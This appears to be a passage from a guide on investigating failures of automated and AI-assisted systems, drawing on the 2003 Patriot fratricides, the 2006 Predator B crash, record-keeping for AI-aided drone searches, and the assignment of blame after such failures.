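Patriot is a ground-based US system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

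In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a battery crew in Kuwait saw a symbol for an *anti-radiation missile*, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The symbol represented the Tornado, which was descending towards its base. The system signalled the aircraft to identify itself but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), listed eight contributory factors and explicitly examined several things that might have changed the outcome.

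| Change | The inquiry's judgement |
|---|---|
| Crew waits before firing | The system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed |
| Battery has its own voice and data equipment, which was still in transit | Crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
| Tornado's encrypted identification signal works | The system would not have classified it as a missile |
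| Battery has the codes for a second, unencrypted signal | The accident would have been less likely |

The inquiry also criticised the software's criteria for recognising a missile, which covered weapons from around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. Crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice with false alarms.

Several changes could each have saved the Tornado, so the cause an investigator names depends on which change they choose. US Central Command blamed the aircraft's identification equipment, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said there was no single cause. The British account is more useful because it also covers what the Patriot units could fix.

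The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. As with the empty images in the worked search, even rare errors add up over that many cases. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. In fact, two of the 11 engagements by US units hit friendly aircraft.

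The F/A-18 was lost despite a precaution adopted after the first accident. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how radar interference then created a false missile track. An officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor, launched at a missile that didn't exist, hit the F/A-18.

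A message such as "prepare, but do not engage, and confirm your mode" could have prevented this. Switching to semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, would have been safer still. Both would have taken time in a real missile attack. After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, which Hawley considers impractical against many ballistic missiles. The rule was never tested because no more ballistic missiles came.

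Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has a personal stake in this interpretation. But the Defense Science Board independently criticised the heavy reliance on automation and recommended more operator control.

### A lever that stopped the engine

A control whose effect depended on the system's mode was also central to a civilian accident. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B flown for US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, without injuring anyone. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated.

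The ground station had two similar consoles, and either could fly the aircraft or work the camera. When the pilot's console froze, he transferred control to the other one. A lever on that console was set to a position that locks the camera's iris in camera mode but cuts off fuel to the engine in flying mode. He hadn't followed the checklist, which required him to match the levers on the two consoles before the transfer.

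The engine stopped. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't realise why. He cut the data link so that the aircraft would follow its lost-link procedure, which included a climb. The aircraft couldn't climb without engine power, and it glided into the ground.

The Board found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor from the control station. It also cited repeated, unresolved console failures, poor maintenance procedures and weak oversight by the agency. An instructor in the room might have caught the mistake, but a console that cannot take control until the levers match would be more dependable, since it doesn't require a pilot with a frozen screen to remember a checklist.

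No AI adviser was involved, but a detector can create similar confusion. If one analyst raises the alert threshold and hands over without mentioning it, the next may take a lack of alerts to mean the ground is empty.

### Records that make a review possible

A reviewer can test only what someone recorded. For the worked search, the team should keep the following.

| Record | Question it helps answer |
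|---|---|
| Original images and video, with the drone's time and position | What could anyone have seen? |
| AI's version, settings and alert threshold | Did an update or a changed setting affect the result? |
| AI's inputs and outputs, including scores too low for a flag | Did the detector miss the walker completely or by a small margin? |
| What each screen displayed, and when someone opened each item | Did the information reach a person? |
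| Radio and chat messages, with sender, recipient and time | What changed as people passed it on? |
| Who had control, and each system's mode | Did a command do what the sender expected? |
| Main decisions, each with a one-line reason | What did people believe before they knew the outcome? |

For a language-model assistant, the inputs include its instructions and every message or document supplied with the question. The team should also save the answer, because the same model can answer differently next time and the provider may later withdraw that version of the model.

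The clocks also have to agree. If the drone's clock is two minutes behind the radio log, the review may wrongly conclude that the analyst had an image before the leader gave an order. Before launch, somebody can photograph all the screens together to record any difference between their clocks.

Software should log as much as possible automatically, because people stop writing things down when they are busy. In the Uruzgan case, the Kandahar command post's log has no entries for two hours from 05:36, while the crew and the analysts were disagreeing about children and the direction of the vehicles. Logs also need to be in a format that investigators can open. The *Twenty-First Report* of the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee lists trouble getting US technical data in a compatible format among the reasons the Tornado inquiry was published late. A rescue team should check that it can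 open its exported logs without the supplier's software. It should also limit access to the logs and set a date for deleting them, since the images may show injured people and bystanders.

Secrecy and missing logs make it especially hard to tell whether AI advice contributed to a failure. Suppose a detector labels a car as suspicious and an analyst agrees. An investigator will see a human misidentification if the log contains only the analyst's decision, but may blame the software for a belief the analyst already held if it contains only the label. Even if a classified report describes the AI's role in full, the public summary could mention only "confirmation bias". The lack of a public finding against an AI system is therefore weak evidence that it gave good advice.

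Even investigators with full access may not be able to establish exactly what caused a failure. The Defense Science Board could see classified material on Patriot but found that there was often too little data to do so.

### Blame and the nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

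An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready, because he hadn't ended the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He traces the accidents to earlier decisions about design, testing, training and staffing. Tests had already shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but the operators' training didn't cover this.

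Investigators can check for misplaced blame by asking whether another trained person, with the same information and time, would probably have acted the same way. If so, punishing the person involved won't prevent a repeat. The Uruzgan crew do less well on this test than the Patriot officer, because the analysts were watching the same video and had told them the vehicles were leaving.

The reply to Elish's concern is that blaming "the system" can leave nobody answerable. Said described the Kabul errors as an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would punish no one. Said repeatedly cautioned against drawing conclusions about other strikes from this one. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul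 Strike* criticised that view as too narrow. If every failure is treated as exceptional, commanders do not have to defend the methods that the strikes share.

Both concerns are justified, and a team can address them by separating the question of who must answer for a failure from the question of who is guilty. A commander can be answerable without having been careless that day, because commanders decide who works the night shift, how crews train and whether a battery operates without its communications equipment. After Uruzgan, the military reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and ordered changes in training. This was closer to the right response than punishing only the drone crew would have been.

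A rescue team can hold a safety review where people can admit mistakes without fear of punishment, and deal separately with recklessness or deliberate violations. The search leader, or whoever runs the unit, should then have to say publicly which changes the unit will make and by when. Otherwise, known faults can persist for years. The Defense Science Board wrote that the military's encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and the board could not understand why nobody had fixed it.
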